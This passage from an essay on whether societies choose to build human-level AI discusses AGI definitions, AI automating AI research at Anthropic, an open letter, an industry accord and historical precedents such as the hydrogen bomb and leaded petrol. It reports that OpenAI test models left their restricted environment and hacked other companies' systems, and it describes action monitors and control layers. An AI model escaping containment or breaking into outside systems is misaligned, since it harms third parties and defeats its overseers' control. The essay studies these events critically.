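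Will Conner raised the separate objection that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Chen and colleagues admit that present models do not do this independently, but reply that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Conner thought they dismissed this requirement far too quickly, given how much experts disagree about it.

Maudlin's objection is philosophically strong but has little bearing on whether a society should have made a choice. If a table of replies could do most people's jobs, those people would lose their jobs whether or not the table understood anything. Conner's objection is more relevant, because a machine that waits for questions poses different risks from one that pursues its own goals.

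The dispute may also have no single right answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that there is no neutral way to combine performance across them into one score. A researcher could choose a list of tasks, weight them and score a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another researcher with an equally reasonable list would get a very different number. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 little more than halfway to AGI only months before Chen and colleagues declared that AGI had arrived.

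Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes few people would make. If so, a society that waits for a machine to match people at everything could be surrounded by superhuman systems long before that happens. In February 2026, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio concluded from this unevenness that scientists need to evaluate AI's particular capabilities and risks carefully, because some of those capabilities may already be dangerous (Rediff, *AGI Dream 'Meaningless': Godfather Of AI*, 2026).

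### How uneven the present level is

The best systems of late 2026 illustrate the problem, because they excel at advanced mathematics but still fail at most of the paid work in one demanding test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

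The index's standard is a professional who does such projects for a living. A typical person would also fail many of them, so a failure rate of almost 59% is weaker evidence than it may seem that human-level AI has not arrived. The index is closer to OpenAI's definition, which concerns valuable work, than to a definition based on what an ordinary adult can do.

Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested something nearer to the second definition in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. These failures count more directly against human-level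 AI, since an ordinary person should be able to answer such questions. However, the test is harsher than everyday life because it includes only questions that a model had already got wrong.

People who agree about how the models performed could still reasonably disagree about whether AI had reached the human level on these questions, depending on what they want a machine for. The single-try score would be enough for some, but others would need consistency.

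The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on whether AI improves in steps too small to notice. A company that compares each model with the previous one may see only modest gains, but a parliament that checked the index once a year would have seen the success rate rise from one project in forty to two in five. Scheduled reviews can therefore make gradual change visible, even if nobody can say which model was responsible.

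### The choice to let AI build AI

In December 2025 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told The Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He thought the result could be a beneficial explosion of intelligence or the moment when people lost control. This choice should have been easier to foresee than most, because a senior figure at a leading company had publicly described it and given it a deadline.

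In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how far AI was building its successors. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the main results. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and about 26% in August. Work counts as led by Claude if a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it with complete autonomy.

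To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 groups, of which 378 were the most specific kinds of task. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Using Claude to grade Claude may bias the results, making them either flattering or alarming. But a steady bias would affect both months, so the steep rise is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 26%.

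A research team can let Claude run one kind of experiment because Claude has become good at it, without ever considering whether AI should build AI. Repeated across hundreds of kinds of task, such choices add up to a large part of what Kaplan described. Anthropic does refuse some steps. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and blocked about one action in every 47,000 in August. With more than a billion actions that month, this comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. But the system checks only whether each action is dangerous, so it could allow every action in a process that people would have rejected as a whole.

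*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses it if its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The heap argument seems to rule out a limit like this, which is arbitrary but definite and which a builder chose in advance.

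The limit proved hard to apply. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate only slightly under two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

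METR had access to the private version and much other confidential data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, its researchers agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that their wider study put the current pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the increase to AI.

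That range runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it, so people can read the same evidence differently. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that it already had. Outsiders cannot easily determine who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the information could help other developers move faster.

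The figures also show why waiting for full autonomy would be a mistake. If the 26% of the work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's central estimate implies a larger contribution from AI. Claude may have led more of the work by October, but AI was probably also speeding up much of the research that people still led. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

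This also complicates the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected adoption to take decades. A company that builds AI can adopt its own product as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Brinsa says the doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check. Progress could be slower on work whose value is hard to measure, so the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe may still appear.

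Whether anyone has made Kaplan's decision depends on what he meant. If he meant letting AI develop its successors with no people involved, nobody had done that by August, and the choice remains open. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing before that happens, and a later section considers speed limits on automated research. But if he meant letting AI take over a large share of the work, people at Anthropic had already made that decision in small parts during the first eight months of 2026, four years before the deadline.

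Outsiders had some warning of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude's score for choosing the next step at difficult moments in real research rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. But the public did not learn how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading until September, so a legislature that wanted to decide before that share reached a quarter would have had to act without knowing what it was.

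## The view that a few people decide for everyone

Critics of the AI industry consider it typical that outsiders learned so late how much of Anthropic's research Claude was leading. They think a small group is deciding whether to build human-level AI: executives decide what to train, investors decide what to fund and a few officials decide what companies may release, while everyone else finds out afterwards.

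Lazar and Pascal made this complaint when they called the pursuit of AGI by a few companies undemocratic. The complaint differs from the claim that competition or gradual change leaves nobody with a choice, because people who make it can often name who chose, and sometimes the date. The remedy would also be different, since a society would only have to change who takes part in existing decisions rather than create a new decision point.

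### The hydrogen bomb

The closest precedent is the American debate of 1949–50 over the hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion by fusing light atoms. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the main participants changed their position, some more than once. The bomb became a major issue only after August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb and some American advisers called for a crash programme to build the "Super", a weapon about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

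The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme, asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff. The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against the effort.

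Some of the reasons were technical. Only building and exploding a bomb would show whether a design worked, although the advisers put the chance of success within five years at better than even. The Super might also destroy no more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. The moral objection was that the weapon's power had no natural limit, since its main fuel was cheap and designers could keep adding more. A bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles could not be aimed only at military targets, so using it would take what the advisers called "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further.

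The committee disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one, but doubted that American work on it would deter the Soviets. They also thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They argued that even without inspectors, instruments could probably detect a rival's test. Oppenheimer first told a lawyer who questioned him in 1954 that the opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he then conceded that his group had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

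In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the five members of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission told President Harry Truman that they had split three to two. The chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed the weapon along with Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would persuade much of the world that the United States had resigned itself to war. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international controls, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

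Dean made the fullest case for keeping the option to build the weapon. He argued that renouncing it in public would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly", alarm Western Europe and have no good effect in Moscow. He thought it a mistake to give up the weapon before anyone had properly judged its military value. He also thought Soviet leaders might put off a war of aggression if they knew that one American bomb could obliterate Moscow.

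On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would try to develop a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. A later article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, concludes that the overruled committee was basically correct. Whether the committee was correct is a separate question from whether the public should have had a say.

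Many leading physicists and officials in several departments knew about the debate, as did Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), a group of eighteen legislators whose staff had been studying the weapon since the autumn. Most of the public did not know about it. The commissioners told Truman that the general principles were already so well known that discussing them would give nothing away, so the need to protect technical secrets does not fully explain why the public was uninformed. They called public discussion inescapable and desirable, partly because they expected leaks. But both sides among them wanted Truman to reach a conclusion and then announce it, and neither proposed asking for the public's opinion. Galison and Bernstein report that many scientists complained afterwards about the secrecy and the closed decision-making. The government kept almost all of the advisers'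 report classified until 1974.

The case meets three of the five conditions for a decision by society. Everyone involved could recognise the weapon before it existed. They had time, since the commissioners expected development to take at least three years. Truman also had the authority to refuse. But his refusal would not have bound the Soviet Union, which the commissioners thought could probably build the bomb about as fast. Fermi and Rabi's pledge and Dean and Strauss's secret talks were attempts to fix that. The people affected had a say only through an elected president and a few legislators, whose voters had heard little or nothing about the question.

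So there was a real decision point despite the race with a dangerous rival, though the race gave the winning side its best argument. The parallel with AI is imperfect. AI has uses outside war, whereas the General Advisory Committee could write that the Super had no known or foreseen ones. And a government agency would have built the Super, so an elected official made the final decision, whereas companies are building AI and make the first decisions themselves.

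### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI made one of those decisions in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, it disclosed that AI models it was testing had left their restricted environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman called this a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). He later said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

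The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two weeks without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models that the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller ones continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company also accepted a lasting increase of about 20%, by its own estimate, in the computing power needed to run the models that its new monitoring covers.

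OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it decided that a model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-ins, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical". In that policy, the company had promised to pause development at this level until it had better safeguards.

This was a decision point, because people with the power to stop considered a danger and stopped, at least in part. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and chosen how long to wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time. A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The two companies may have faced different risks, but outsiders could not easily check either judgement, and none of them had the job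 of choosing between the two. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official said only that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra. OpenAI released the model in September.

The US government sometimes overruled frontier AI developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and allowed others. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these restrictions applied to models that already existed, and Nolan reports that the administration imposed them with few rules and little transparency. A citizen who wanted to object would not have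 known what standard officials were applying.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

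The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it was published, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter of them were anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to run Safe Superintelligence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

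Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the open letter. Altman's name was not on it when Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* appeared, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many of the industry's leaders were worried, but weaker evidence of what its workers think.

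The signatories did not say who should decide when to use the tools they wanted, but one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote in a comment that democratic processes should set the pace of progress, not individual companies. He added that voters and legislators cannot decide without information about what the companies are training and using internally. He wanted greater openness within the United States to come first.

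Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, made a different criticism. The signatories wrote of slowing down "to realize AI's potential", which Soares said assumes that AI is a good thing in need of some extra care. He said that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about AI, the bridge would close immediately. By this reading, the signatories had already decided to build the most advanced AI and were asking for help only with the speed. The blogger thezvi finds Soares too harsh and thinks the letter was deliberately vague so that people with very different fears could sign it. The vagueness probably won the letter more support, but it also makes it hard to tell how many of the signatories think society should be able to refuse.

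Some critics suspected the signatories of trying to write rules that would protect their employers from competition. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replied that he had signed simply because he agreed, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

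A rival letter, dated four days earlier, defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, as another answer to the concentration of power. Willison reports that the 235 companies behind it, including Nvidia and Amazon, argued that keeping advanced AI inside a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers. OpenAI later signed this letter also. Open models spread power over how people use AI, and outside researchers can examine them, but they don't help someone who would prefer that nobody build the next model.

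### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

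They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any ability to help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
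4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's measures have no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text allows that governments might one day make the measures law. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled and said the companies were accepting responsibility.

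All four layers concern how carefully a company builds a model, not whether it should build the model at all. Independent directors could presumably stop a project they thought too dangerous, but they answer to the company's owners, not to everyone whose life AGI would change. The accord might make accidents less likely, which is worth having. But it gives society almost no more say in whether AGI is built, since the president and six companies agreed on it among themselves.

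### Whether an industry can pace itself

Twelve days before the accord, Karpf (2026) argued against this kind of arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He was responding to an essay in which Amodei proposed, among other things, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to the incentives involved, and O'Callahan's defence of the signatories' motives does not address this. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefited the company and could be revised whenever they got in its way.

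Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the industry's funders pay them well, they will depend on the people they are checking, but if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He expects the evaluators and the companies to end up like Arthur Andersen and the energy company Enron, whose fraud Arthur Andersen failed to expose as its accountants. The same worry applies to the auditors in the White House Accord, which leaves compliance to the companies.

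OpenAI's pause is the best evidence against Karpf, because it cost the company money and no law required it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought it could be a guide for the future. She described pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, "either by choice or because they have to". But two weeks is a short test of an industry's willingness to hold back. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. Karpf had also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Altman did announce that OpenAI would delay its own until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

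People who defend leaving these choices to insiders usually argue that only insiders can see the danger in time. No legislature could have acted on Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, because OpenAI had only just identified it. Legislators often learn about such risks from company disclosures. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a warning shot.

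However, insiders do not always see the danger first. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Insiders who do see a danger do not always have the power to act on it. Basu writes that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Truman overruled Oppenheimer's committee on the hydrogen bomb, although it knew as much about the weapon as almost anyone.

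The defence is much stronger for stopping than for going ahead, because a pause leaves the public free to decide later. Smyth similarly told Truman that a decision against the Super would be easier to reverse than a decision to proceed at full speed. So expert knowledge can justify giving engineers the power, and even the duty, to stop the work in an emergency, without justifying letting them decide for everyone that it should continue.

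Altman has said that people should run the future, and he told Axios in September that they need to be at the centre of global decision-making (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He was contrasting people with AI, whereas critics who think a few people are deciding for everyone want to know which people he means.

### The clause that defined AGI in a contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained one of the few formal procedures for declaring that AGI exists, a clause that left the declaration to OpenAI's board. The procedure required somebody to know when AGI had arrived, but the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute worth billions.

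Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its later versions. According to a news report in December 2024, the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but has little to do with it. A narrow system might qualify if it sold well enough, while a system that could do nearly everything a person can might not if competition kept its price low.

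In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later they signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2026) described its payments to Microsoft as running through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from this that the clause is no longer in effect.

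| Version | Who decides that AGI exists | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses its rights to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods, and OpenAI stops sharing revenue |
| April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Nothing, since fixed dates now govern the licence and the payments |

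The panel was an improvement on a declaration by OpenAI alone. OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither was a neutral judge. But under the announced terms, the experts could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make, so they would have had no role if OpenAI built AGI and said nothing. The terms also gave them no power over whether OpenAI should build AGI, and by the time they confirmed that it had, the chance to refuse would have passed.

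A legislature could still borrow the idea by appointing a panel that did not have to wait for a company's announcement, and attaching public consequences to its findings, such as a compulsory review before anyone trained a more capable system. The companies' experience suggests that this would be hard to do with a term as disputed as AGI. It also supports the view that a few people are deciding for everyone. The clause affected how two companies would divide the proceeds of a technology that could change everybody's life, and they could rewrite it, and then apparently drop it, without consulting anyone else.

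## Technologies adopted without a decision

Many people think that powerful technologies usually arrive without anyone asking the public, the way that contract clause disappeared. If they are right, human-level AI would be unusual only in its effects. Leaded petrol, the atomic bomb, social media and ChatGPT seem to support this view. These cases can show which of the five conditions for a decision was missing each time, but not how common such arrivals are, because they leave out the technologies that people didn't adopt. Maas writes in his Verfassungsblog essay that even his long list of abandoned technologies is probably too short, since many left no public record.

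### Collingridge's dilemma and Winner's sleepwalkers

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why societies struggle to make choices about technology. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course, but it doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories and customers have arranged their lives around the product. Control by then "has become costly and slow", he wrote (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

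The first of the five conditions requires only that people can recognise a capability in advance. Escaping the dilemma is harder, because people must also predict the effects of widespread use. An engineer may know exactly what a machine will do and still have no idea what will happen once a billion people use it.

Collingridge believed some control was possible. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, such as keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on just one, and choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large plants.

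Uncertainty also tends to favour the people who profit from an activity. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's problem, describes a related argument about fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic estimate, and the fleet catches too many.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner blamed inattention more than ignorance for the adoption of technologies without a decision. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he accused modern societies of "technological somnambulism". He meant that people "willingly sleepwalk" while technology changes the world around them, according to a review in boundary 2 online. Winner thought they do this partly because they see tools as neutral and think only their use needs judging. He did not think the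 process was inevitable. According to the lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he rejected technological determinism because it ignores the real choices along the way.

Collingridge and Winner give different reasons to expect that human-level AI will arrive without a decision. If Collingridge is right that nobody can know a technology's effects in time, public attention will make little difference. Paying attention earlier would help if, as Winner argues, people could know the effects but don't look.

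### Leaded petrol

By 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors had found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would linger at street level on busy roads.

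*A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, traces what happened to his warning. The official whose division would have investigated objected that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and he preferred to rely on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had collected experimental data but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

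General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. By August 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the fuel, the right to approve anything the bureau published. Bureau staff kept the word "lead" out of their letters in case they leaked. That October, five of the 49 people processing the additive at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died, and 35 fell seriously ill. Some hallucinated, and the newspapers called the product "looney gas". New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned it. The day after the fifth death, the bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public.

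Few people believed the bureau, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference with industry, scientists and trade unions. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed. He was describing the second half of Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did.

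Sales had stopped by then. Rosner and Markowitz date the suspension to the end of the conference, but *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) gives 5 May, about two weeks before the conference opened. The Surgeon General had appointed these seven scientists to settle the matter, and they had about seven months. They studied 252 men, 134 of whom drove cars that ran on leaded petrol or worked in garages that handled it. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if states regulated it properly.

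The study could not have found the worst of the harm, because it included no children and the drivers had used the fuel for only about two years. Howell and colleagues knew the study was too small and too short. They warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. That research never took place. The Ethyl Corporation paid for later studies instead, and its scientist Robert Kehoe found no evidence of a hazard.

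By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of American children under six surveyed between 1976 and 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health officials now act at 3.5 micrograms. McFarland and colleagues estimate that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points or so, or between two and three points per person, according to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*.

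Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries still used it in 2002. *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), from the United Nations' environment agency, UNEP, reports that Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale. UNEP estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths each year.

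The third condition, a body with the authority to refuse, was missing at the national level. Henderson told the conference that the Surgeon General could neither permit nor forbid the fuel, and needed an act of Congress even to spend money investigating it. He added that the law would already have covered petrol if it were a food. Cities and states could ban the fuel, and some did, but only within their own borders. Unions at the conference gave the people affected some say, but children and foreigners had none.

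Neither Collingridge nor Winner fully explains this case. Scientists identified the danger before the first sale, and the public was paying attention, since the story was on front pages for days. The seven scientists also made something close to a decision, but they assumed that a company may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful. Many health officials thought it unfair to ban the fuel without such proof. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, which would keep a substance like this off the market until someone proved it harmless. He was asking for what Lazar and Pascal call a greenlight.

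### The atomic bomb in 1945

The United States government decided to build the atomic bomb, but historians disagree about whether anyone decided to use it. The question matters for AI because companies also have to decide what to do with a system that already exists.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote in his memoirs that President Harry Truman's decision was "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". Isegoria's blog post *American strategy was based upon the assumption* (2025) reprints the passage. Groves also wrote that nothing committed the United States to using atomic weapons at the start, but that it became "increasingly committed" to using them as the government spent more money and effort on them. The project cost $2 billion and lasted only a few years, so a technology can become entrenched long before anyone buys it.

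William Clayton, who sat on the Interim Committee of officials and scientists that advised Truman on the bomb, gave a similar account. The Common Reader's *Who decided to drop the bomb* quotes him recalling that no meeting had ever voted on whether to use the bomb or seriously discussed the question.

A US Army (1957) history takes the opposite view, that the decision was Truman's "and his alone". It shows that officials considered alternatives. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected, and in a poll of more than 150 of them, about two thirds favoured demonstrating the weapon first. Four leading physicists reviewed the idea and reported that they could see no demonstration likely to end the war. That December, Truman said he had made "the most terrible decision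 a man ever had to make". Even Groves (1963) told an interviewer that the choice had belonged to the president.

*The Most Awful Responsibility* (December 2025), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, examines the records of what Truman knew about the atomic bomb. Truman's first full briefing on it lasted no more than 45 minutes. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one", and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Most scholars have not taken this at face value, but Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it. Truman had just agreed with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to spare the city of Kyoto. Wellerstein argues in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that Truman mistook this for a choice between a city and a military base, when Hiroshima was also a city of civilians. In an interview, Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), Wellerstein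 adds that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman was even shown the strike order, which Stimson and General George Marshall approved.

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop because he could not bear to kill "all those kids". Wellerstein regards the order as Truman's first properly informed decision about the bomb.

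He acknowledges that his reading is an interpretation, and it depends partly on taking a private journal literally. But a more moderate version has wide support. In an earlier blog post, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2013) reports the historian J. Samuel Walker's view that scholars were converging on a middle position, in which officials took for granted that they would use the bomb and Truman did not weigh it against an invasion. The surviving evidence of debate also fits this position, since officials argued much more about how to use the bomb than about whether to use it.

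The fifth condition was clearly missing, because the project was secret and the public had no say. The other conditions look unusually favourable. Truman had more than three months between his briefing and Hiroshima, he had the authority to refuse, and no other country had a bomb, so his refusal would have bound everyone able to use one. If Wellerstein is right, the first condition failed as well, because Truman did not understand the plans he was being asked to leave alone. Once he did, his order of 10 August was enough to interrupt them. A leader can therefore have the time and power to decide and still let a plan go ahead because nobody asks him to decide.

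### Social media feeds

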